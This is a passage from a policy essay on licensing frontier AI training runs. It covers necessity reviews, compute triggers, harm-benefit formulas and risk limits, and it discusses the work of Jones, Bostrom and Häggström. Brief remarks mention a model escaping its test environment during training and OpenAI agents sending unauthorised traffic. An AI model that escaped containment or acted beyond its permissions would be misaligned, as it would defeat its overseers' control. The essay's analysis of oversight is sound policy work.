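The panel also considers a narrow model trained only on computer code. It would need a third of the computing power and might find flaws as well as the general model. But that ability would also make it useful to criminals, so it would be about as dangerous in this respect. A narrow model is safer only if it lacks the dangerous ability.

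Waiting four months would let the company finish a better monitoring system. The current model could keep looking for flaws during that time, so hospitals would lose little. Restricting the new model to 300 vetted security teams would also keep most of the benefit, because these teams would carry out most of the repairs. But this restriction would not protect anyone if the model got out of its test environment during training.

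The board refuses the run because the current model already offers most of the benefit. The company appeals, arguing that the board just counted flaws, even though the 100 that only the new model would find include the most dangerous ones. The court agrees that the board should have considered how serious the flaws were and orders a new decision.

The board now learns that 30 of those 100 flaws could shut down a hospital. It permits a smaller run, in which the company trains its current model further to find such flaws. The run may start once the monitoring system is ready, and only the vetted teams may use the resulting model.

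A year after deployment, a different expert finds that the model works as promised but that hospitals have fixed only half of the flaws it found, because they have too few engineers. When the company next applies to train a better model for this purpose, it will have to explain how finding more flaws would help.

The invented case shows that the alternatives test can change a project without stopping it. The outcome also depends heavily on the choice of measure, since the current model looked adequate when the board counted flaws but inadequate when it considered how serious they were.

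### Models with no single purpose

The company in the example had one main use in mind, but a real frontier model has thousands. No applicant could list them all, and the most valuable use might be one nobody has thought of. A board that refused to count unknown uses could block a model that would have led to a major medical discovery.

However, an applicant does not need to list every use if five of them bring enough benefit to justify the run. If the uses it can describe do not justify the run, it is asking outsiders to accept a risk in return for benefits it cannot describe. Unknown uses can also be harmful, so it would be wrong to count only the good ones. As a compromise, a board could follow the Bremen court's approach to basic research by giving some weight to conceivable uses and looking at what the developer's earlier models had achieved.

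Gebru and Torres draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that "undefined systems" such as artificial general intelligence cannot be properly tested for safety, unlike systems with specific applications. On this view, the lack of a clear purpose is a reason not to build the model. That goes too far as a rule, because a tester can still check whether a general model helps people make weapons. But it would be odd to excuse an applicant from explaining a model's benefits because the model is too general.

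A harder problem is that the applicant chooses the five uses and could pick ones for which every alternative works badly. The board could ask which uses the company expects to bring in most of its revenue. For example, if the application describes curing diseases but the company plans to make most of its money from advertising, the review should cover advertising.

### Reviews slower than the models

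The 2026 US pathogen policy aims for a recommendation within 90 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that models that reach the top of its capability index stay there for a median of about seven weeks. A rival could therefore overtake a developer that finished a model and then waited 90 days. Esquibel and Boyd propose review boards for AI modelled on university ethics committees, but think the weeks or months of delay such committees cause would be unrealistic in AI development.

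The comparison is less damaging if the review happens before training. The seven weeks measure how often the lead changes among all developers, not how long one developer takes to plan and train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that a frontier run is expensive, takes a long time and follows a lot of planning. A company could apply while still preparing its data and computers, and lose little or no time. If its rivals also had to apply, the review would not change the companies' order much. But it could not delay a rival in another country, which might build the model anyway.

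Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because engineers adjust the training runs as they go. If a board had to approve every adjustment and could take up to 90 days each time, most work would stop. The board could instead approve a programme of runs with a ceiling on computing and capability, as an authority can approve a series of animal experiments for up to five years. The developer would return to the board only if it wanted to exceed the ceiling.

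Rosenbacke and colleagues see danger in the gap between how fast companies build models and how fast reviewers can check them. They want companies to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Each company would also state in advance what the checkers must finish before it takes the next step. Otherwise it builds up "review debt" by training a new model before anyone has resolved the open questions about the last one. Their example is OpenAI's two-month delay in understanding its agents' unauthorised traffic, despite full access to its own systems. Some reviews may be too slow, but a gap can also mean that a company is training models too fast for anyone to learn from the previous one.

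The board may not meet its official time limit, however. The European Commission overran its deadline for chemical permits under REACH by almost a year on average, but applicants could carry on in the meantime. In the illustrative procedure they could not, so a delay would have the same effect as a refusal until the board decided. A right to ask a court to order a decision after 90 days would help, but only if the board had enough staff to make one.

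### Deciding when a run begins

A rule about training runs must define what counts as a training run. Developers used to pretrain a model once and then release it, so a reviewer could count the computing used. But *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) attributes current advances to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and notes that there is no agreed definition of frontier AI. If the term means the most capable models, the boundary moves with every release, and a fixed computing threshold soon stops matching it. Newman and colleagues likewise warn that computing thresholds have significant limitations.

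If only runs above 10²⁶ operations need permission, a developer could also avoid review by training the same model in three smaller runs. The illustrative procedure prevents this by adding up all the computing since the last permit. Its second trigger, capability, covers a model that becomes dangerous with little computing. But this trigger depends on the developer's forecast of the model's abilities, and a developer that wants to avoid review has a reason to underestimate them. Random audits could compare these forecasts with later test results.

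Keeping the threshold up to date is also difficult. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution. This requirement would protect companies from a sudden expansion of the rules, but it could leave an outdated threshold in place for years. A legislature could instead let the board adjust the threshold within a set range.

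Some gains in capability involve no training. The expert in the invented case got the current model to find 200 more flaws just by letting it search for longer. The company could do the same without a permit, and so could a criminal with access to the model. A review of training runs would miss such gains. To cover them, the board would also have to review major changes in how companies use a model, which would add many more cases.

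Any trigger for review will be imprecise, missing some risky runs and catching some harmless ones. But companies already have to recognise a run well enough to budget for it and, as OpenAI showed in 2026, to pause it. These errors are a reason to audit and revise the trigger, and they matter less if a few very large runs account for most of the risk, which is uncertain.

### Knowledge inside the companies

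Few people outside the AI companies know how to train a frontier model, and much of what the companies know is secret. A board might therefore have to accept a developer's claim that a smaller model would not work. Schuett and colleagues agree that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but they think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. This gives some support to reviewing individual applications.

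A necessity review also needs less confidential information from the applicant than a safety review does. Hospitals know whether they need help finding software flaws, and the panel can test models already on the market. Competitors would have reason to point out that their products can do the job, as producers of safer pigments did in the lead chromate case. The main exception is the new model's likely capability, which only the applicant knows.

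The panel would still need some confidential information, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows how a law could require it. But a government office holding copies of several companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves, so it would be safer for experts to work on the developer's own computers where they can. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose leaving the evidence with the supervisor and publishing a summary that gives a reason and a time limit for anything withheld.

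Public comment is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Competitors can suggest alternatives only if they know what the applicant wants to achieve, and an early announcement could reveal its plans. The board could publish the intended uses but not the size or method of the run. Competitors could then say whether existing models would serve those uses, though they might still learn something valuable.

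Experts who understand these models have often worked for one of the companies or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend fixed terms, declarations of interest and a waiting period before supervisors can join a company they have overseen. They accept that these measures would only reduce supervisors' dependence on the companies and make it visible. A long waiting period could discourage good candidates, who can earn far more in industry.

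### Protection for established developers

A permit application costs about the same to prepare for a small company as for a large one, so large companies can afford it more easily. They also have lawyers and a record of earlier models to show the board. Experience with American certificate-of-need laws for hospitals suggests that such rules can keep out newcomers.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Malgieri and Pasquale would apply their rules first to the most troubling practices of the largest firms, and extend them to smaller firms only gradually, if at all. A high computing threshold has a similar effect, because few companies can afford a training run above it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that smaller developers could share supervisory services and that the companies under review must not write the rules. They expect this to narrow the gap only partly.

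The alternatives test creates a particular problem for a newcomer large enough to need a permit. Suppose a new company wants to train a model as capable as the market leader's and sell access at half the price. The board could refuse because the leader's model already does everything the new one would do. The same argument would apply to every later applicant, giving the leader a legal monopoly.

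To avoid this, the board could count lower prices as a benefit, as Norway's drug authorities did under the need clause. It could also require that an alternative be available to the intended users at a price they can pay. The leader's model would then block the newcomer's only if the leader offered a similar price. The newcomer's model might also add less danger than the leader's did, because the ability would already exist. Still, each additional copy would give people another chance to steal or misuse it.

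The objection remains serious because the leader would still benefit from having trained its model before the rules existed. If existing models never needed a permit, only newcomers would have to prove a need. UK radiation law favours existing practices in much the same way. A fairer rule for AI would also require developers of existing frontier models to apply for a permit within a year or two.

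### Whether a reviewer has standing to judge need

Some people would reject a necessity review even if it were quick, well informed and fair to newcomers, because they think no reviewer has standing to judge what a lawful business needs. A clothing company does not have to prove that anyone needs another pair of jeans. It risks its own money, and customers decide whether the product is worth having. Officials who overrule those customers substitute their own preferences. American gas regulators took a similar position when they declined to second-guess Spire's decision to book space in its affiliate's pipeline.

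A legislature can legally give a reviewer this standing. Parliaments have already done so for uses of radiation, and a company in Britain cannot lawfully sell radioactive necklaces, however many customers want them. But the objection also has some force as an argument about whether a legislature should do this. A state that demanded proof of need for every product would be slow and oppressive, and would probably be wrong about many of them.

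The need for independent review depends on who bears the risk. If a pair of jeans sells badly, the company and its investors lose money. If a training run leads to a catastrophe, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing another product. Someone has to decide for them whether the run is worth the risk, and at present that is the developer, which receives much of the benefit.

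This reasoning also limits when a review is needed. If a run poses almost no danger to outsiders, a reviewer has little reason to ask what it is for. REACH follows this principle for chemicals whose risks are adequately controlled. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring a necessity review only when the developer cannot show that a run is safe. If the safety standard were as high as the one for nuclear plants, which OpenAI admits it cannot yet meet, most frontier runs today would probably need a review. Fewer would need one as the evidence on safety improved.

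## Weighing the harms and benefits of a training run

If a developer cannot show that a training run is safe, a reviewer has to decide whether its benefits are worth the risk. Bateson's cube has no common unit for harm and benefit, so the following example uses invented units for both.

A company wants to train a model that would bring 100 units of benefit. Existing models already bring 80 of them. The run has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do 50,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 50 units.

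The right baseline is a world with the existing models, because they will still be there if the reviewer refuses the run. Against that baseline, the run fails because it adds only 20 units of benefit and 50 units of harm. It would pass if compared with a world without AI, because the benefit would then be counted as 100 units.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers now rely on "marginal risk", the difference a model makes relative to a baseline, but choose different baselines. A reviewer should insist on the same baseline for harms and benefits. Otherwise, an applicant could make almost any run look good by comparing its benefits with a world without AI and its dangers with a rival's latest model.

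### If a rival would do it anyway

Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will make an equivalent run if the reviewer refuses this one, and that the rival will stay out if this run goes ahead. After a refusal, the expected benefit from the rival's run is 18 units and the expected harm is 45. Approval would bring 20 and 50, so it adds 2 units of benefit and 5 of harm, each a tenth of the earlier figure. The added harm still exceeds the added benefit, so the run is still not worth doing, but refusing it now reduces expected net harm by only 3 units instead of 30.

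The verdict reverses if the rival is careless enough. If the rival's run had a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, refusal would leave an expected harm of 90, compared with 50 after approval, so the applicant's run should go ahead. The rival's risk only has to exceed about 0.107% to reverse the verdict. An applicant could therefore win approval by being very slightly safer than its rival, and no reviewer could measure such a small difference.

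This works only if the applicant's run displaces the rival's. If both go ahead, approval prevents none of the rival's harm and adds all 50 units of the applicant's own. The added benefit is still only 2, because the rival would probably have supplied the rest.

| Baseline | Added benefit | Added expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | Pass |
| Existing models | 20 | 50 | Fail |
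| Existing models and an equally dangerous rival, whose run this one displaces | 2 | 5 | Fail |
| The same, but the rival is twice as dangerous | 2 | −40 | Pass |
| Existing models and a rival who goes ahead either way | 2 | 50 | Fail |

In general, the reviewer should approve the run if:

(1 − p) × B > H − p × d × R

B is the benefit the run adds to existing models, and H is its expected harm. R is the expected harm of the rival's run, p is the chance that the rival goes ahead after a refusal, and d is the chance that approval would stop a rival who would otherwise have gone ahead. The formula assumes that the rival's model would bring the same benefits and that both models together would be no more useful than one.

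A reviewer could estimate B by testing existing models, as the expert in the illustrative procedure did. H and R are much harder to estimate because they depend on the chance of a catastrophe. Reviewers could easily overlook d, but it can decide the case. If the rival is twice as dangerous as the applicant, approval makes sense only when it has more than a 53% chance of stopping the rival's run. A chance that high seems unlikely among companies competing for the lead, because a new model from one may lead the others to move faster.

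The argument that a rival will train a similar model anyway is weakest when the rival needs permission from the same reviewer, who could refuse both. If the reviewer accepted the argument in that case, two companies could each win approval by citing the other's plans. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that if companies count the danger from competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A reviewer can avoid this by counting only the rival runs it cannot stop, such as those in another country.

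### Growth against the risk of extinction

Most published attempts at this weighing are about AI as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year costs people the equivalent of 6% of their consumption and gains them 10%, so they should keep running it. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, more than the gain, so they should stop immediately.

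Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should eventually stop running the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money comes to matter less, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they already are. In that case they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. At 2, well-being can't rise above a certain level however rich people get, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

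In a second model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is a world without AI in which consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

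If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a risk of extinction both affect people's chances of survival.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. At a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the risk that is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because losing the future counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

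These limits are too generous for a single training run, because Jones compares AI with no AI. Suppose existing models would already raise growth to 8%, and the new run would raise it to 10%. With a risk aversion of 2 and no change in the death rate, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 0.5% instead of 4.9%.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and does not claim to settle whether anyone should stop AI. He also leaves out spending on safety, which he covers in a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* considers pausing AI. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and with the new code, pausing came out better in some cases. A reviewer can use results this sensitive to see which assumptions matter, but not to reach a verdict.

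### Years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures harms and benefits in years of life instead of money. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

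Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points, because 2.5% of people would die during that year. Suppose launching today carried a 20% risk. Under his formula, launching immediately is best if research cuts the remaining risk by 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is about eight months if the cut is 10% a year and two and a half years if it is 50%. At 90% it is only about 15 months, because research soon removes most of the risk.

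A reviewer could use these figures only for a run that is likely to lead to superintelligence. If a model would bring a cure for one disease forward by a year, its benefit would be the lives saved in that year, not 1,400 years of life for everyone.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A critic on the forum LessWrong said the paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, but expected people to quote it in favour of speeding up AI development anyway. Someone replied in its defence that it was one component of a more complex view.

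Another problem with adding up years of life is that the total does not show who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would count as worthwhile in the simplest version if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. His later versions, in which each extra year of life counts for less, are somewhat more cautious, but they still depend on a total.

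### Does safety research need frontier models?

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the capability quickly, then pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing and use it to help them. In some of his scenarios it is even worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify a training run:

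1. Somebody will eventually build much more capable models.
2. Those models will have dangers that researchers cannot find or fix by studying weaker ones.
3. If a careful developer builds one early, researchers will have time to fix the dangers before anyone deploys such a model widely.
4. What they learn will reduce later risks by more than the run adds.

The claim that somebody will build such models repeats the rival argument. If refusing to train them could prevent them altogether, nobody would need to learn how to control them. Flu researchers have a stronger case for working on dangerous viruses, since a pandemic strain could evolve on a poultry farm, whereas a frontier model exists only if somebody trains it.

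Some evidence suggests that weaker models are not enough for safety research. OpenAI's tests failed to predict how its long-running model would behave in July 2026, and the company wrote better tests after watching the model fail. But developers still have plenty to learn from their current models. Amodei has argued that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years ago. That is a reason to do more of this research now as well as to want better models.

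The developer also has to use the time it gains. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts any current lead at a few months. A company that released its new model as soon as possible would add the danger without doing much of the research.

Whether the research would reduce later risks enough to justify the run can be calculated. In the invented example, the run's benefits fall 30 units short of its harms, which total 50. Suppose its safety research would cut the risk of a later, more dangerous run from 1% to 0.9%. With 50,000 units at stake, that reduction is worth 50 units, which raises the benefits to 70, and the run passes. But if researchers could achieve half of that reduction with existing models, the run's research would add only 25 units, so the benefits would total 45 and the run would fail.

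The alternatives test therefore depends on how much researchers can learn without the new model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that first puts all its computing into safety research and then develops new models at the pace it had originally planned. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts development a year late can match that pace with an eighth of its computing instead of half. In Gan's scenario, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

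Gan based the scenario on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. The scenario also assumes that lessons from today's models will carry over to stronger ones, which proponents of the safety-research argument doubt. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so neither side can prove its case, and the run fails review if the applicant has the burden of proof.

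The wording of the aim also affects which alternatives the reviewer can consider. If the aim is to study the proposed model, only that model will do. If the aim is to reduce the danger from future AI, the reviewer can also consider longer work on existing models, a smaller new model, or a single model shared by researchers from several companies. Even if none of these is good enough, the argument supports only a run in isolation, with time set aside for research before deployment, and not a separate run by every company.

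### Unknown probabilities and permanent losses

A reviewer who weighs harms against benefits needs a probability of catastrophe. In the original example, the run's expected harms equal its benefits at a risk of 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, so the reviewer has to be able to tell that risk from one of 1 in 1,000. Nobody can estimate the risk from a frontier model that precisely. Koessler and colleagues explain that there are few past incidents to learn from, that experts poorly understand why AI systems fail, and that companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. A company can also use the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions.

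Experts can be badly wrong even about a system they designed. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Utilitarians, who judge an action by the total well-being it can be expected to produce, reply that reviewers make an estimate whether or not they write it down. A reviewer who approves the run implicitly estimates that the risk is below 0.04%. It is better to state the estimate openly, using a range if one number would be misleading. If the reviewer thinks a risk of 0.001% and a risk of 1% are equally likely, the expected harm is about 250 units, almost all of it from the higher figure. Uncertainty is therefore no reason to assume that the risk is small.

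This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle who chooses the range. If the upper figure were 0.05% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be about 13, and the run would pass.

Some losses, such as human extinction, are also permanent, while a company can recover from a year of lost sales. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently, which could justify stricter limits.

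A utilitarian can deal with this by using a larger estimate of the loss. If the 50,000 units left out future generations, the true loss might be 5 million, and even a risk of 0.001% would then outweigh the benefit. Waiting also has some value, because a reviewer can approve a refused run next year but cannot undo a catastrophe.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and later progress will not bring them back. But a reviewer should count only the deaths that the run under review would have prevented, which for most runs would be a very small share of the total.

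### Risk without consent

Even an accurate total would leave out how the harms and benefits are divided. The run would get the same score whether the 20 units of added benefit went to patients around the world or entirely to the company and its customers. In either case, people who gained nothing would share the risk.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares risky AI development to a taxi ride. A bridge begins to lift, and the driver asks a family in the back seat whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, and unlike the driver, AI developers haven't asked the people they put at risk.

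*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent and argues that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and instead wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

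Utilitarians reply that refusing to allow a training run also affects people who never agreed to the refusal. A patient who dies waiting for a cure did not consent to the delay. Governments also allow roads and power stations without asking everyone at risk from them. But governments can limit those dangers and compensate the victims, and compensation would be impossible after extinction.

Fairness can favour an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer one, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, their preference is a reason to launch sooner. Jones likewise expects people with low incomes to accept more risk in return for higher living standards. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching these people, so a reviewer should ask the applicant to show that they would.

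Whoever decides may also accept more risk than the public should. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take, but that it would be rational for selfish actors to take even larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a developer, even one that fears a catastrophe as much as everyone else does.

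A worldwide vote on every training run would be impractical. A legislature could instead decide how much risk anyone may impose on the public and leave reviewers to apply that limit.

### Fixed limits

Other industries have such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

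A limit can also be stricter on large accidents than a simple sum of expected harms would be. Dutch nuclear rules require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. By that rule, a loss of 50,000 units would have to be a million times less likely than a loss of 50.

Fairness is one reason for a fixed limit on risk, which stops a large benefit to some people from justifying an unlimited risk to others. Radiation law limits each person's dose for a similar reason, even when the practice that exposes them is justified. A limit that a legislature sets in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

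AI companies have mostly not set such limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that their thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended that it state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

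Choosing a cap on risk is difficult. The AI Futures Project has suggested a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, according to Gan. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. A much lower cap could require years of delay if safety research turns out to be unproductive.

Applying a fixed risk limit also requires the same unreliable estimates as weighing harms against benefits. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and then rely mainly on those thresholds because they are easier to test. They add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

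A run can meet a limit and still be pointless, so limits and harm-benefit weighing work better together. Suppose the law allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The run in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it would fail regardless of its benefits. If the company cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would fall to 5 units, well below the added benefit of 20. The reviewer would then only have to ask whether a less dangerous model could provide the same 20 units.
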